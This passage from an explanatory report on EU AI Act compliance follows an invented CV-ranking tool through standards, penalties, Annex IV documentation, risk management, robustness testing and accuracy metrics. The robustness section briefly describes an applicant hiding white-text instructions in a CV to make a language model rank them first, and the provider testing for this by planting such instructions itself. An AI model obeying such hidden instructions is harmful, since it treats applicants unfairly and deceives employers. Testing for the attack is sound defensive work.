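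The standards may also be harder to finish. In February 2025, about a dozen European Commission officials reviewed all the existing drafts. The Commission reported a year later that they had found problems with the standards' structure and scope, the level of detail in the technical requirements, and how the standards fitted together. The Commission was worried about the delays but did not plan to write common specifications at that stage. It raised the possibility of guidance to fill the gaps and said it would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate.

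A provider that wants to prepare now can work from the drafts, which probably resemble the final texts in many respects, but doing so gives it no presumption of conformity.

### Do standards bodies decide questions of rights?

A useful standard on bias would have to address in some way how differently a hiring tool may treat men and women before its provider has to act. The technical committee writing the standard would be making a decision about discrimination if it set a limit, and would leave each provider to make that decision alone if it did not.

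Writing to Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies corporate lobbying, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that fundamental rights in a product safety law "might appear as a new challenge". The group was not reassured and complained in July 2025 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions.

Its complaint concerned Joint Technical Committee 21, where CEN and CENELEC develop the AI standards. The group argued that a few large companies dominate the work, and that the public cannot find out whom the experts represent. It wanted the committee's minutes and working documents published, and consultants to disclose their clients. It relied on two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the court held that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in access to them.

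Standards are legally voluntary. Article 17 allows companies not to apply them in full, as long as they explain how they will comply instead. But a company that does this gives up the presumption of conformity, and the provider of a biometric system also has to pay a notified body. Many providers will therefore treat a cited standard as mandatory.

Another reply is that the standards organisations do not make the final decision. The European Commission described several checks in its February 2026 answer to the Ombudsman. Seven of its officials observe the committee's work but do not take part in the drafting. Before citing a standard, the Commission assesses whether the text protects people to the level the Act requires, whether it is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and whether its tests are reproducible. After citation, member states and the European Parliament can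 object formally, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the reference.

These checks can stop a standard that contradicts the Act, but they are weaker where the Act is vague. The Commission acknowledges that it may not interfere in a standard's technical content as long as the standard meets the legal requirements and the organisations have followed the procedure. If the law requires only "appropriate" accuracy, several quite different limits could pass the review, so the committee would choose among them.

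The committee's membership therefore matters. The European Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts, but the Commission holds no official statistics on membership. The "independents" could also include consultants with industry clients, which was one of the complainant's worries.

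Consumer and worker groups take part in the standards work. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in all the working groups and, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. The EU pays ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade unions €366,000 for all their work on standards, not just AI. The Commission's evaluation found that such groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process. The Commission also defended a central role for industry, arguing that the work needs technical experts and that companies are the main users of the standards.

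The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, took the complaint about secrecy seriously. In a letter of April 2026, published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the 2024 ruling covers finished standards but doesn't settle whether the public may see agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission held that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law and releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

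Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. In the decision, summarised in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she concluded that the standards go through a meaningful substantive review before the Commission approves them. She also urged the Commission to press the standards organisations for more transparency. Her finding supports the Commission's claim that it does more than rubber-stamp the texts, but it concerns how the Commission does its job, not the legislators' choice to leave such questions to standards bodies.

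### Penalties

Article 99 of the Act sets maximum fines, and member states lay down the detailed rules. A provider that breaches its duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This applies to a provider that never carries out the assessment, signs a declaration for a system that does not comply, or discards the file after two years.

A provider that gives authorities or notified bodies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request faces up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, again whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the lower of the two amounts is the limit in both cases. This makes a large difference:

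| Provider of the CV-ranking tool | Maximum for breaching its duties | Maximum for misleading authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Small business with €20 million in turnover | €600,000 | €200,000 |
| Large company with €2 billion in turnover | €60 million | €20 million |

Although the maximum fine for misleading information is lower, a company that doctors a test report to conceal a breach could also be fined for the breach itself. But the rule on misleading information only covers replies to a request, and under internal control an authority may never make one.

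Authorities can impose less than the maximum penalty. They consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected, whether the company acted deliberately and how well it cooperated. Under Article 83, the authority first orders the provider to correct formal defects, such as a missing CE mark or database entry. If the provider does not, the authority can restrict sales of the system or take it off the market.

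## Technical documentation: design choices and known limitations

The technical documentation is the main evidence for a declaration of conformity, and an authority that later doubts the declaration will probably begin by requesting the documentation. The provider must keep it up to date after the system goes on sale, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 11*.

The technical documentation must demonstrate that the system complies and give authorities and notified bodies enough clear information to judge compliance for themselves. These aims can conflict, because a company that writes to persuade may leave out what a sceptical reader would need.

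### The nine items in Annex IV

The European Commission's *Annex IV*, a page in its online guide to the Act, lists the minimum contents. The provider must cover each item as far as it applies to the system:

| Item | What the file must contain | Possible content for the CV-ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General description: intended purpose, version, hardware and software, user interface, instructions for use | Ranks applicants for office jobs; version 3.2 replaces 3.1 |
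| 2 | Development: methods, design choices, architecture, data, human oversight, planned changes, tests, cybersecurity | Why the tool learns from past interview invitations |
| 3 | Functioning and control: capabilities, limits, accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes | Lower accuracy for people returning from a career break |
| 4 | Why the performance metrics suit the system | Why agreement with recruiters is a sensible measure |
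| 5 | The risk management system | How the company identifies and reduces risks to applicants |
| 6 | Relevant changes over the system's life | A note on each retrained version |
| 7 | Harmonised standards applied, or the solutions used instead | EN 18286 for quality management, the company's own method for accuracy |
| 8 | A copy of the declaration of conformity | The signed declaration |
| 9 | The system for evaluating performance after sale, with the monitoring plan | A quarterly comparison of rankings with recruiters' decisions |

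Item 7 could mean a lot of work for early providers, because a provider with no harmonised standard to apply must describe in detail how it meets the requirements. With only the quality management standard available, the company behind the CV-ranking tool would have to explain its own approach to data, logging and accuracy.

The Commission must publish guidance on item 9, with a voluntary template for the monitoring plan, by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin. The original Act provided for a uniform template. The European Union argued in the recitals to the 2026 amendment that dropping the uniform template would let providers fit their monitoring to their own organisation.

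### Design choices, assumptions and trade-offs

Item 2, which takes up about half of the annex, requires the provider to record, among other things, its key design choices and the reasons and assumptions behind them, including assumptions about the people it intends the system to be used on. The provider must also state what the system is "designed to optimise for" and how much the different parameters matter.

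For a hiring tool, the choice of what to optimise may be the most important one in the file. No dataset records who would have been the best person for a job, so developers need a measurable substitute. They could train the tool to predict whom recruiters will invite to interview, who will get the job, or who will still be there after two years. A tool that predicts invitations will learn the recruiters' preferences, including any unfair ones. One that predicts length of stay may mark down people who moved often for reasons unrelated to their work. An employer who sees only a score from 0 to 100 can't tell which of these the tool predicts.

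The provider must also document its decisions about trade-offs, but only those that concern the technical solutions it adopted to meet the Act's requirements. Suppose the company accepted slightly less accurate rankings from a simpler model because recruiters could see which parts of a CV had raised or lowered the score. It must document that choice, since the Act requires both accuracy and interpretable output. It is less clear whether it must document a decision to test fewer languages to launch sooner. Read strictly, that decision is a commercial compromise rather than a technical solution, but the provider would still have to report its effect on accuracy under item 3.

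If the company built the tool on someone else's model, it must describe how it used, integrated or modified that model. This matters for software based on large language models, because another company may have made many of the design choices that shape the ranking.

### Data provenance and signed test reports

Where relevant, the provider describes its training data in datasheets. These cover the data's origin, scope and main characteristics, and how the data were obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned. The idea comes from *Datasheets for Datasets*, a set of questions about a dataset's purpose, composition and upkeep. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) describes the set as a de facto standard.

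Data cleaning can change which people a tool works well for. If a company building a hiring tool discards every CV with missing dates, it may remove many people with irregular careers from the training data, leaving the tool few examples of them to learn from. A reader can suspect this only if the technical file records the rule and the number of CVs it removed.

The provider must also describe its testing procedures, the test data and the metrics, including those for potentially discriminatory impacts. It has to include test logs and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". Because the requirement covers all reports, a company that ran five tests and filed only the most flattering report would not have met it. An investigator can question the person who signed a report about how the test worked and who decided that the result was good enough.

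A signed report is much less useful if nobody can tell which version of the system it describes. Lucaj and colleagues therefore recommend that companies keep each version of the documentation unchanged. They offer separate templates for data, models and applications, so that each team documents its own part and refers to the others instead of copying them. They consider earlier templates for the AI Act too general. Use Case Cards, for example, record a system's intended purpose and stakeholders but not the technical work throughout its lifecycle.

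The group, which includes staff from Volkswagen, Capgemini and Zalando, revised the templates after feedback from users. It then tried them on a dataset of skin tones, a model that finds human silhouettes in photographs, and a safety system for construction sites. These trials show that people can fill in the templates but did not measure whether the resulting documents were accurate.

### Limits for particular groups

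Under item 3, the provider must state the system's expected overall accuracy and its accuracy for the specific persons or groups the system is meant to be used on. The overall figure can hide a serious problem, because it will still look good if a tool works well for 95% of applicants and badly for the other 5%.

Annex IV does not name the groups, and almost anyone of working age may apply for a job, so the provider has to decide which breakdowns to calculate. It may lack the data for some groups. Measuring bias and obtaining the data for it are separate problems, but the documentation should at least make clear which groups the provider examined and which it did not.

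The same item covers foreseeable unintended outcomes, which the provider should already know from its risk assessment. Item 4 requires the provider to explain why its metrics are appropriate. A company that measures the CV-ranking tool by its agreement with recruiters would have to justify that choice here.

### Two sample entries

The following entries are invented. Both describe the same version of the CV-ranking tool. The vague one could come from a sales brochure:

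> The tool uses advanced machine learning to identify the most suitable candidates. Its training data are large and diverse, and it has performed well in tests. As with any AI system, results may vary for some groups, and recruiters should use their own judgement.

The other gives a reader something to check:

> Version 3.2 ranks applicants by the estimated probability that a recruiter would invite them to interview. The development team assumed that past invitations are a reasonable guide to suitability, but has not compared them with later job performance. The training data are 412,000 applications to 38 employers in Germany and the Netherlands from 2022 to 2025. Version 3.1 also used the time since an applicant's last job, which the team removed because it lowered the ranking of people returning from a career break. In test T-114, which covered 6,000 applicants whom recruiters had invited,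 the share that the tool also shortlisted fell from 81% in version 3.1 to 78% in version 3.2. Among the 600 applicants with a break of more than a year, it rose from 58% to 69%. The remaining gap is a known limitation. The team has not tested CVs in languages other than German, Dutch and English. The test results are in report T-114, dated 12 March 2027 and signed by the head of testing. The test data are stored unchanged as set 27-B.

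No test result could contradict the vague entry, because it contains no claim about how well the tool performs or for whom results vary. An authority can use the detailed entry to request set 27-B, run version 3.2 on it and count the applicants. If the share for people with career breaks comes out at 50%, the company will need to explain the discrepancy.

The detailed entry also lets a critic challenge the reasoning while accepting the numbers. Recruiters may have overlooked good applicants who had taken parental leave. If so, the tool learned from those decisions and the test counted them as correct. The 78% measures agreement with recruiters, and according to the entry, nobody has checked whether the recruiters were right.

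The detailed entry makes the company look worse because it discloses a weakness and a loss of accuracy. If a court or authority obtained it, it would be much more useful to a rejected applicant's lawyer than the vague entry. That gives companies a reason to write vaguely, especially under internal control. But the vague entry omits information that Annex IV requires, so a company that relied on it would be in breach even if the tool worked perfectly.

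### What employers learn from the instructions for use

Without access to the file, employers depend on the instructions for use, whose contents appear in the European Commission's *Article 13*. The provider must supply "concise, complete, correct and clear information" that deployers can understand. Much of what the file contains does not have to reach them:

| Information | In the file | In the instructions |
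|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Yes | Yes |
| Overall accuracy and the metrics used | Yes | Yes |
| Known circumstances that could reduce accuracy | Yes, as limits of performance | Yes |
| Accuracy for particular groups | Yes | "When appropriate" |
| Information about the training and test data | Yes, where relevant | "When appropriate" |
| What the system optimises for, assumptions and trade-offs | Yes | Not on the list |
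| Signed test reports | Yes | Not on the list |

The company could therefore comply with the list without telling employers that the tool predicts recruiters' invitations. Article 13 also contains a general duty to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and a strict authority might conclude that deployers cannot do this without knowing what the score predicts. The list is a minimum, so the company can explain what the score predicts even if the list doesn't require it.

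The phrase "when appropriate" gives the provider some room to omit figures for particular groups. Omitting them would be hard to justify for the career-break gap, because another point on the list requires the provider, without that qualification, to disclose any known or foreseeable circumstance in which use of the system may lead to risks to fundamental rights. If women take more career breaks than men, for instance, the gap could contribute to discrimination.

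Helpful instructions would tell recruiters how to act on the figures. In test T-114, the tool missed 31% of the applicants with long career breaks whom recruiters had invited, compared with 22% of all invited applicants. The instructions could give these figures and tell recruiters to read the CVs of applicants with long breaks themselves, whatever the tool's score.

Stating the limitation in the instructions informs someone who can act on it, but also leaves that work to them. A recruiter with 400 applications may have bought the tool to avoid reading them. Applicants could also look up the limitation, since the public EU database includes the instructions.

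### Disclosure by earlier providers

The company that sells the CV-ranking tool may not have built all of it. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company becomes the provider of someone else's system if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The earlier provider is then no longer the provider of that system, but it still has to help the new provider.

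The original Act already required the earlier provider to cooperate and hand over the necessary information. The 2026 amendment, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, spells out what this includes where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with the provider's duties
- information about "known limitations and failure modes"
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

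Suppose a software firm sells a program that finds similar documents in an archive. A recruitment company adapts it to match CVs with job descriptions, and so becomes the provider of a high-risk system. If the software firm knows that its program often skips text in two columns, it must now disclose this. The flaw is a nuisance in an archive, but in a hiring tool it could make somebody miss out on an interview because of the layout of their CV.

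The firm can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A single sentence in the terms of use might be enough. A recruitment company that adapts the system anyway still becomes the provider, but it gets neither the documentation nor the warning about columns. Cautious software firms will probably add such a sentence routinely, which would leave new providers without help when they know least about the system.

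A company that supplies part of a high-risk system, such as a language model or a program that extracts text from CVs, and the system's provider must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers that publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Since the amendment, breaching either the duty to cooperate or the duty to make a written agreement can lead to a fine, with the same maximum as for a provider's other breaches.

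Under these rules, a supplier can only pass on what it knows or has agreed to find out. If the archive firm has never tried its program on CVs, it has no failures with CVs to report.

### The simplified form for smaller companies

The original Act let small and medium-sized businesses provide the Annex IV information in simplified form, and the 2026 amendment extended this to small mid-caps. The European Union's stated reason was that these companies face administrative burdens similar to those of smaller firms and should not have to meet the full rules all at once as they grow.

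The Commission must create a form for the simplified route, and companies that choose this route must use it. Notified bodies must accept the form in their assessments. The amendment sets no deadline for the form, and the Commission had apparently not published the form by late 2026.

The form simplifies how a company presents the nine items but does not remove any of them, so a start-up would still have to state what its tool optimises for and where it performs badly. How much detail it must give will depend on the form's fields. A single box headed "Known limitations" would encourage entries like the vague sample, while separate boxes for the group, the metric, the result and the report number would encourage entries like the detailed one. A short form with separate boxes might well produce better documentation than a long free text.

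The simpler form is meant to reduce costs for small providers, but a provider's small size does not protect applicants from harm. A ten-person company can sell a tool that ranks hundreds of thousands of people.

### How completely developers document their models

Without Annex IV files, the nearest evidence is voluntary documentation on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Developers can describe a model or dataset there in a public document called a card. These cards matter for hiring tools too, because a company that uses a free component may have no other information about it.

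*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards and recorded whether each covered eleven subjects in detail, only mentioned them, or left them out. Developers seem to document mostly what other developers want to know. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs. About 65% covered safety evaluation, and about 60% covered bias and fairness, often superficially. Only about 20% addressed how a user could interpret the model's output.

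The cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for information about usage. A reader comparing the limitations of ten models might have to look under ten different headings. This inconsistency supports using a fixed form.

Mamirov and colleagues also built an automated scoring system, partly based on Annex IV, in which three language models vote on how complete the public information is. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3 in total. Some large developers, including xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, reached about 80%, while most providers fell below 60%. These scores are of little use for assessing a hiring tool, because the researchers chose the weights themselves and gave tests for fairness and bias only 3% of the total, compared with 5% for cyber risk. The language models checked whether information was present, not whether it was correct.

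Documentation of data looks even weaker. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) cites Kapitsaki's analysis of 11,682 popular dataset cards, of which only 3.47% described the source data and 6.81% had a section on bias and limitations. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) also found that few dataset cards had a section on limitations, but that these sections tended to be long. This suggests that developers who look for limitations usually find plenty to write about, and that a missing section is poor evidence that a dataset has no limitations.

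Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than 4.2 million cards, as of September 2026, for references to the AI Act. Two people classified every match by hand. They found 1,394 English-language cards that referred to the Act, or 0.033% of the total. About four in five of these contained statements about compliance and responsibility, usually a sentence or a paragraph long. Some owners declared that they complied, and others said compliance was the user's responsibility. Few explained how anyone had complied.

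The low total doesn't prove that developers break the law, because the duties for high-risk systems had not started, many models on the platform will never be part of such a system, and companies may keep their legal documents elsewhere. The content of the statements is more worrying, because a bare claim of compliance gives the next company in the chain nothing to use in its own file.

Developers also face competing ideas of what good documentation is. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) compared 26 guidelines on ethics and AI with three documentation frameworks, three quantitative studies and ten actual model cards, and derived 43 ethical requirements for documenting a model. Voluntary cards fall well short of this list. Legal duties and fines should lead to better documentation, though the threat of a fine may also encourage companies to fill every section with cautious, general statements.

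### A test on two open-source systems

*Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, November 2026) tested how much a reader can learn from the documentation of two real systems, one that ranks CVs for hiring and one that analyses medical scans. It used TERE4AI, a tool that reads a system's public documentation but not its code, extracts facts about the system, works out its risk level and writes a list of requirements tailored to it.

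The TERE4AI study started with 128 public repositories and kept only those that met five conditions, including that the files stated the facts needed to determine the risk level. Even so, TERE4AI found three documentation files for a hiring system and two for a medical one. Of the 44 facts it looked for about each system, 38 remained unknown for the hiring system and 39 for the medical one.

These numbers make the gap look somewhat larger than it is. Some of the 44 facts concern practices that the Act bans, and the developer of an ordinary hiring tool has little reason to state that the tool does none of them. But the missing information mattered for the medical system. Three of five experts classed it as high-risk, one thought the Act prohibited it, and one could not tell. Two of the five commented that the documentation did not support the rule TERE4AI had used to classify the system.

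TERE4AI generated 250 requirements from this thin material. The five experts in AI ethics rated a sample of 37. A majority considered all 37 correct and complete, and 36 specific to the system. The experts rated almost everything highly, so their ratings could not separate stronger requirements from weaker ones. They were not lawyers, and the researchers had recruited them through their own network.

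The experts compared each requirement with the wording of the Act and a summary of the system, but did not examine the system itself. Five of the 18 sampled requirements for the hiring tool named program files that none of the experts had opened. A sixth expert, whose incomplete ratings the researchers reported separately, objected to having no way of knowing what those files contained.

A small company could use such a tool to find out what it still has to do. But if software can produce fluent, specific text with the right legal references from three files, a well-written Annex IV file is weak evidence that much work went into it.

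### What a reader can establish from the file

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) divides the ways of checking a system into controls and tests. Controls, which include documentation, establish who is accountable and make decisions traceable. Tests provide evidence of how the system behaves. The paper treats both as necessary and ranks neither above the other.

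The detailed sample entry ties the claim about career breaks to a version, a test and a data set, so an investigator can trace it to its origin. It also names the person accountable for the result, and it is precise enough that someone could prove it wrong. If a dispute arises years later, the company cannot easily claim that it did not know about the gap.

The entry could still be false. The head of testing might have signed a report that contains a mistake, or the same applicants might have been in both the training data and the test data, which would make the tool look better than it is. A reader could not detect either problem from the report alone and would need access to the data and the system.

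A limitation that nobody looked for is even harder to detect. Suppose the tool misreads CVs that blind applicants have prepared with assistive software. If the company never tested such CVs, it can complete all nine items honestly without mentioning them, and a reader cannot tell whether the tool handles them well or was never tested on them. Annex IV requires the provider to describe the tests it ran, but does not explicitly require it to list those it did not run. The sample entry's sentence about untested languages is therefore more useful than it looks, although it covers only a gap the team had noticed.

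## Risk assessment and testing for unintended outcomes

Technical documentation can only record weaknesses that somebody has found, and Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider to look for them. The provider must run a risk management system, a routine in which staff list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how serious it would be, take measures against it, test the AI system and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They repeat these steps throughout the AI system's life.

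### The cycle in Article 9

According to the European Commission's *Article 9*, a page in its online guide to the Act, the provider has to take four steps:

1. It identifies and analyses the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when deployers use the system for its intended purpose.
2. It estimates and evaluates the risks that may emerge under intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse.
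3. It evaluates any other risks that monitoring after sale brings to light.
4. It adopts appropriate and targeted measures.

Tests help the provider choose the measures. They must also show that the system performs consistently and meets the Act's other requirements.

Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on risk management adds that it can be deliberate or accidental. A recruiter who is short of time might use a CV-ranking tool to hide every applicant with a score below 70, although the company that sells it intends the score only as a guide to reading order. Another might use the same tool to rank nurses, although it was built for office jobs. The company has to estimate both risks because both uses are predictable.

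The wording leaves a small gap because the measures in step 4 are meant for the risks from step 1, which mentions only intended use. Taken alone, this would let a provider estimate the risk of misuse and then do nothing about it. But paragraph 5 of the article requires the provider to reduce the risks from all the steps as far as technically feasible, so a careful provider will cover misuse too. Under Recital 65, the provider need not retrain the system for this purpose. A limit in the software or a clear warning may be enough.

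Paragraph 5 also ranks the measures. The provider first tries to remove or reduce a risk through design, then adds controls for risks it cannot remove, and finally informs deployers and, where appropriate, trains them. The last step includes warnings in the manual, which are usually the cheapest measure.

The provider must consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. Under the draft standard, vulnerability can be temporary, for example because of job loss or a change in health. Many job applicants would therefore count as vulnerable when the tool ranks them.

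Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. If an employer demands a degree for a job that does not need one, the tool will apply that unfair criterion, and the provider may argue that the employer is responsible. The provider could still warn employers about such criteria, which weakens that argument, but it is also the first to decide what it can "reasonably" do.

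### One risk from cause to remaining risk

The table continues the invented example of the CV-ranking tool, whose documentation recorded a weakness with career breaks:

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cause | The tool learned from past invitations, and recruiters had often passed over people with career breaks. Version 3.1 also used the time since an applicant's last job. |
| Situation | A recruiter with 400 applications reads only the top of the ranking. |
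| Harm | A suitable person loses the chance of an interview, perhaps because of an illness or a young child. |
| Foreseeable misuse | The recruiter hides all low scores, so nobody can notice the mistake. |
| First estimate | Version 3.1 missed 42% of the applicants with a break of more than a year whom recruiters had invited. |
| Measures | Design: remove the time since the last job. Control: mark low-ranked applicants with long breaks for a recruiter to read. Information: explain the reason in the instructions. |
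| Threshold, set before the test | Tool and recruiter together miss no more than 25% of these applicants. |
| Test | After the design change alone, the tool missed 186 of 600 (31%). In a trial with the control added, 126 of the 600 remained unnoticed (21%). |
| Remaining risk | About one in five still loses the chance. The test cannot count suitable people whom recruiters never invited. |
| Decision | The head of product accepts the remaining risk and sets a date for a review. |

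Article 9 requires the provider to define its metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" before testing. If the company had waited until it saw the 31% result, it could have chosen a threshold of 35% and avoided the work on the control. Under the draft standard, the test plan is a written document in the risk management file, so a reader could check whether it is dated before the results.

The control, a mark next to an applicant's name, creates another risk because it draws attention to the career break, which some recruiters may hold against the person. The company would need to add a row for this in its risk assessment. It must also judge the overall remaining risk, because faults can add up. An applicant with a career break and a two-column CV might be affected by two faults that each look tolerable alone.

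### Probability times severity

Engineers often rate a risk by multiplying its probability by its severity, for instance after scoring each from 1 to 5. This works reasonably well for injuries. Suppose one fault in a machine bruises one operator in 100 each year and another breaks the arm of one in 10,000. Accident records supply the frequencies, and doctors and insurers have experience comparing bruises with fractures. The manufacturer can sensibly start with the higher-rated fault.

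Multiplying probability by severity can be seriously misleading when the risk is to fundamental rights. Suppose two hiring tools each wrongly reject one applicant in 100. The first makes its mistakes at random, while the second rejects every blind applicant, and blind people make up 1% of those who apply. Averaged over all applicants, the probability of a wrongful rejection is the same for both tools, as is the severity of a single lost interview, so the two risk scores are equal. This average hides the fact that the second tool shuts an entire group out of work, which a court would probably treat as discrimination.

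Severity is hard to put on a scale. In the draft standard, an interference with a fundamental right counts as harm even if the person suffers no detriment. For example, reading an applicant's private data without permission counts as harm even if she gets the job. There is no accepted way to decide how many such intrusions equal one unfair rejection. The frequency of harm is also uncertain, because rejected applicants seldom learn the reason and there is no equivalent of accident records.

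The law permits restrictions on some rights, such as privacy, under certain conditions, but permits none on absolute rights, such as the right not to be tortured. A low probability of violating an absolute right therefore cannot justify the risk. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, notes that giving fundamental rights the same weight as product safety considerably complicates risk management.

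Neither the Act nor the draft standard requires providers to multiply scores. The Act refers only to a combination, and the draft states that its definition of severity does not imply a number. A provider could count the people a fault affects and describe the severity in words, by stating what they lose, whether they would find out, and whether anyone could put it right. This makes risks harder to rank, but a ranking based on invented scores has little value.

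### Who decides what is acceptable

Article 9 requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who makes that judgement. Under internal control, the provider does. In the worked example, the decision about how many people with career breaks may lose an interview is made by the head of product, whose company earns money if the tool goes on sale.

The draft standard puts some limits on this freedom. The provider must establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft does not specify acceptable levels. It defines acceptable risk by reference to "the current values of society", which are hard for a company with thirty employees to determine. It describes consultation as useful for taking different views into account and recognises that advocacy groups, independent experts and others can represent the people affected. This text may still change.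 In Germany, the public could comment on CEN-CENELEC's draft until 11 November 2026, and the planned publication date is 30 March 2027.

The problem was already visible during the negotiations on the Act. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the Commission's original approach unworkable. The proposal required that "any" remaining risk be judged acceptable. The article supported amendments to add reasonableness and a weighing of costs and benefits, involve stakeholders more, and provide more regulatory guidance. The final text refers to the "relevant" remaining risk and covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce, but it does not mention costs and benefits or require the provider to consult applicants.

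Others can later dispute a provider's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. A market surveillance authority may find the risk too high, and a rejected applicant may sue for discrimination. Having documented the risk as acceptable would not defeat the applicant's claim. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, points out that providers can assess risks to rights, but only courts can ultimately decide whether somebody has violated one.

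Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use a system. These are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer is not on this list, so the provider may be the only one to assess the CV-ranking tool before the employer uses it.

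A provider that wants an outside opinion can apply to a regulatory sandbox, where it develops and tests a system for a limited time under the supervision of a national authority. Ahern doubts that many providers will find this attractive. The authority cannot relax the rules, companies worry about confidentiality, and completing the sandbox does not give the provider a presumption of conformity.

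### How companies assess risks to rights today

FRA based its report on 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts, conducted between summer 2024 and early 2025. The AI systems studied were in use or under development in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly examined data protection, technical faults, and legal or business risks, and some also looked for bias.

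In employment, nobody mentioned the freedom to choose an occupation and the right to engage in work, which is probably the right a hiring tool affects most directly. One provider held quarterly meetings about the assumptions behind its test data and felt that this amounted to a risk management system, although it didn't call it one. One deployer had measured bias by gender and age, which raised awareness but led to no new policy or process.

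The sample is small, the duties did not yet apply, and many interviewees were waiting for guidance, so some may do better by December 2027. Still, a list of foreseeable risks depends on what its author can foresee, so a team that has never thought about the right to work will not test whether its system interferes with that right.

Interviewees also relied heavily on human oversight to reduce risks. The agency warns against relying on it alone, because people tend to trust a system's output too much and can be biased themselves. The control in the worked example has this weakness. It reduced the figure from 31% to 21% in a trial, but the recruiters may have known they were being observed, and they may read fewer of the marked CVs when they are busy.

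### Accuracy and robustness under Article 15

Risk assessment determines which failures matter, and Article 15 governs how well the system must work. For robustness, the European Commission's *Article 15* requires the system to be "as resilient as possible" against errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. This is stricter than the "appropriate level" in the article's first paragraph, and the text does not explain how the two fit together. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions, which earlier research had largely neglected.

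Robustness can be easier to test than accuracy. The company could take 500 CVs and produce a second version of each with the same facts, but in a two-column layout, with a few typing errors or as a scan. It could then count how many applicants move more than ten places in the ranking. Nobody has to know who the best applicant is, because the ranking should stay roughly the same regardless.

The cybersecurity rules cover attempts to manipulate the system, including inputs designed to make a model err. For example, an applicant might hide an instruction in white text in a CV to get a language model to rank them first. The company can test whether this works by planting such instructions itself.

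If a system keeps learning while in use, its provider must eliminate feedback loops or reduce them as far as possible. When a hiring tool learns from interviews it helped arrange, the people it wrongly ranked low are missing from its data on successful candidates because they were never interviewed. The next version is then even less likely to rank similar people higher.

### How metric, data and threshold change the verdict

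The Act uses the word accuracy loosely. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) explain that the Commission's request to the standards organisations defines it as a system's capability to perform its task, which is broader than the statistical measure of the same name. They argue that before a provider can call a system accurate enough, it has to choose which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them and where to set the threshold. Each choice involves a judgement about which errors people should have to accept.

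The main example is software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. One app advertised an accuracy of 99.8%. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program which always answers "no melanoma" could be about as accurate without finding a single case.

The same thing can happen in hiring. Suppose that 1,000 people apply and experienced recruiters would invite 50 of them. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, precision is the share of shortlisted applicants whom recruiters would invite, and recall is the share of those 50 people whom the tool finds:

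| Tool | Applicants shortlisted | Found, out of 50 | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 30 | 96% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 150 | 45 | 89% | 30% | 90% |
| Shortlists nobody | 0 | 0 | 95% | None | 0% |

Tool A is the most accurate, and the useless program is more accurate than tool B, but tool B clearly has the best recall. An employer who wants a short list will care about precision, while a good applicant would much rather be ranked by tool B.

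Developers often combine precision and recall into a single number, the F-score. The usual version weights the two equally and gives A a score of 0.60 and B a score of 0.45. If the developer instead uses F2, which gives recall more weight, the ranking of the same two tools reverses, with B at 0.64 and A at 0.60. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that outsiders find it hard to trace a developer's preference for one metric in a combined score, and they see advantages in reporting the metrics separately.

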